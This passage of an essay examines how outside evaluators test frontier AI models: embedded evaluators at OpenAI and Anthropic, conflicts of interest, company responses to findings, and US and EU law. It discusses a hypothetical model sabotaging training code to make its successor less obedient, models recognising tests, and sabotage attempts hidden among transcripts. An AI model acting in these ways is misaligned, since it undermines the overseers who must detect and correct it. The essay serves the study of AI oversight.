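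Apollo gives three reasons why testing at the last checkpoint is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Suppose a company has a model write training code for six months, and in the third month the model inserts a flaw that will make its successor less obedient. An outsider who tests the model in the sixth month may find that it behaves perfectly, and would have to inspect the code to find the flaw. If the company never releases the model, there may be no outside test at all.

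The second reason is that safety often depends on the company as much as on the model. Two companies could use identical models, but one might monitor every copy and have staff investigate each alarm, while the other monitors half the copies and sends alarms to a mailbox that nobody reads. A test of the model would give the same result for both companies.

Third, a finished model that behaves well in a test may simply have recognised the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints can compare the finished model with them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this in the study of o3 and found that the model's references to being tested rose tenfold during training. Earlier checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared and what the training was rewarding at the time.

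These are good reasons to examine development, but the final test is still necessary. A company can introduce a fault in the last week of training, and attackers will use the released version.

### Access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that evaluations produce useful results once companies have given evaluators access. Access lets evaluators look for problems, but the public learns something only if their methods would probably have found any that existed.

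A calculation with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a training run produces 10 million transcripts, and the model attempts sabotage in 100 of them. Evaluators with full access have time to read 10,000. If they choose at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt. With the same access, if they first build a search that flags 100,000 transcripts, including 80 of the 100 attempts, and then read 10,000 of those, they will see eight attempts on average.

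Evaluators who rely on the developer's own monitoring system to choose what they read will miss whatever it misses, so METR's freedom to devise its own searches at OpenAI is valuable. For the same reason, an evaluator should report how it searched and what rate of misbehaviour it could have missed, as with the zero successes in 100 hacking attempts.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests are hard to repeat in this setting because a second group can't analyze the same confidential records unless the company also gives it access.

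Apollo itself doesn't claim that access is enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It recommends that they try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's intentions.
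- Strong tests don't provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims help readers because an evaluator can't quietly replace them with easier ones after seeing the evidence. But some are easier to disprove than others. One clear case would refute the third, while evaluators could argue for a long time about whether training "rewarded" subversion. The choice of claims also limits what the exercise can reveal, since Apollo could confirm all four without testing whether the model helps people attack hospitals.

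### METR's friends and funders

In September, a month before Anthropic announced the agreement, Gyges wrote the sharpest attack on this kind of arrangement. Gyges argued that METR isn't independent of Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they check. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

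METR publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report in May and disagreed with the company again in November, which is some evidence that it is not lenient. Gujarat's auditors never did this to the factories that paid them. But friendship can also affect which questions people think to ask. If METR's staff and Anthropic's learned the subject from the same people and share the same assumptions, METR could be entirely honest and still miss what Anthropic missed.

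Money is less of a problem for METR than for most evaluators. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can withstand losing a company's goodwill. But it isn't fully self-sufficient. AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The harder it would be for METR to pay for the models itself, the closer free use comes to operational dependence.

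METR also works with several developers. Apollo Research considers this an advantage for outside evaluators, because a group that studies many companies' models can develop expertise in scheming that no single developer needs for its products. But if METR's methods can't detect a certain kind of deception, Anthropic and OpenAI may both receive wrongly favourable reports for the same reason. A second evaluator with a different background would reduce this risk more than additional METR staff would.

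The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The law requires those examiners to be there, so a bank can't remove them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic, by contrast, made a public promise to METR. Breaking it would be embarrassing, but that is a weak safeguard if keeping the promise would mean a long delay to an important model.

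### What companies do with outsiders' findings

An evaluator can find and publish evidence of a real danger without changing anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 of those as significant risks.

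For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a change, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on a finding. It doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the risks, because a company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsiders. Some findings may also have concerned old models that the company was about to withdraw. The reports date from before the agreements of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether embedded evaluators will have more influence.

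When a company says it has repaired a weakness that an evaluator reported, readers need a second test to know whether the danger has gone. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would make companies' reactions more consistent. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do the follow-up if the company lets them stay long enough. Transluce's six weeks will probably end before OpenAI has changed much in response.

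### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws that make companies disclose more about their safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use any. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can punish a developer that invents a result, but developers still design their own tests.

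New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual audit.

Auditing a company's compliance is a different job from building a test. Suppose the company in the hospital example promises in its framework to run 40 hacking exercises, give the model ten attempts at each and withhold any model that scores above 50%. An auditor who finds from the records that the company did this will certify that it kept its promise, even though the target network has no defender and no staff.

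The audit has some value. In the earlier example, if an auditor rules out the suspicion that the company tried five versions of its test, the chance of danger after a pass falls from 8.4% to 5.3%. But the auditor can do nothing about a flaw in the test that the company promised to run.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance to make clear how much an audit can prove. The lowest level consists of audits of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce are limited in time and scope. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic is more continuous, but it relies on the company's cooperation, which an auditor at the highest level must be able to do without.

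The European Union comes closer to requiring outside tests. Companies that sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, agree to test their most capable models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed under the Code, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none who were qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few groups can do the work.

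The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a power that none of the private agreements contains. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the appointed experts don't need the company's invitation, the company can't choose lenient ones or end their work after a bad result. The experts still need the skill to build a demanding test, which the law can't give them.

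### Amodei's proposal for a law

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation for the leading AI companies. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

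Such a law would partly answer the objection about authority, since a company could no longer end all outside evaluation when it became inconvenient. The evaluators' independence would still depend on who chose and paid them. If each company could still select its own evaluators, the law would require every company to adopt the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and could absorb the cost of the new duties more easily than a small competitor. But a power to block training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

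The length of the wait would also determine which tests are possible. METR's assessment of automated AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would just fit into 90 days. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to take four months, so an assessment of that length would still be unfinished when the company was free to start using the new model.
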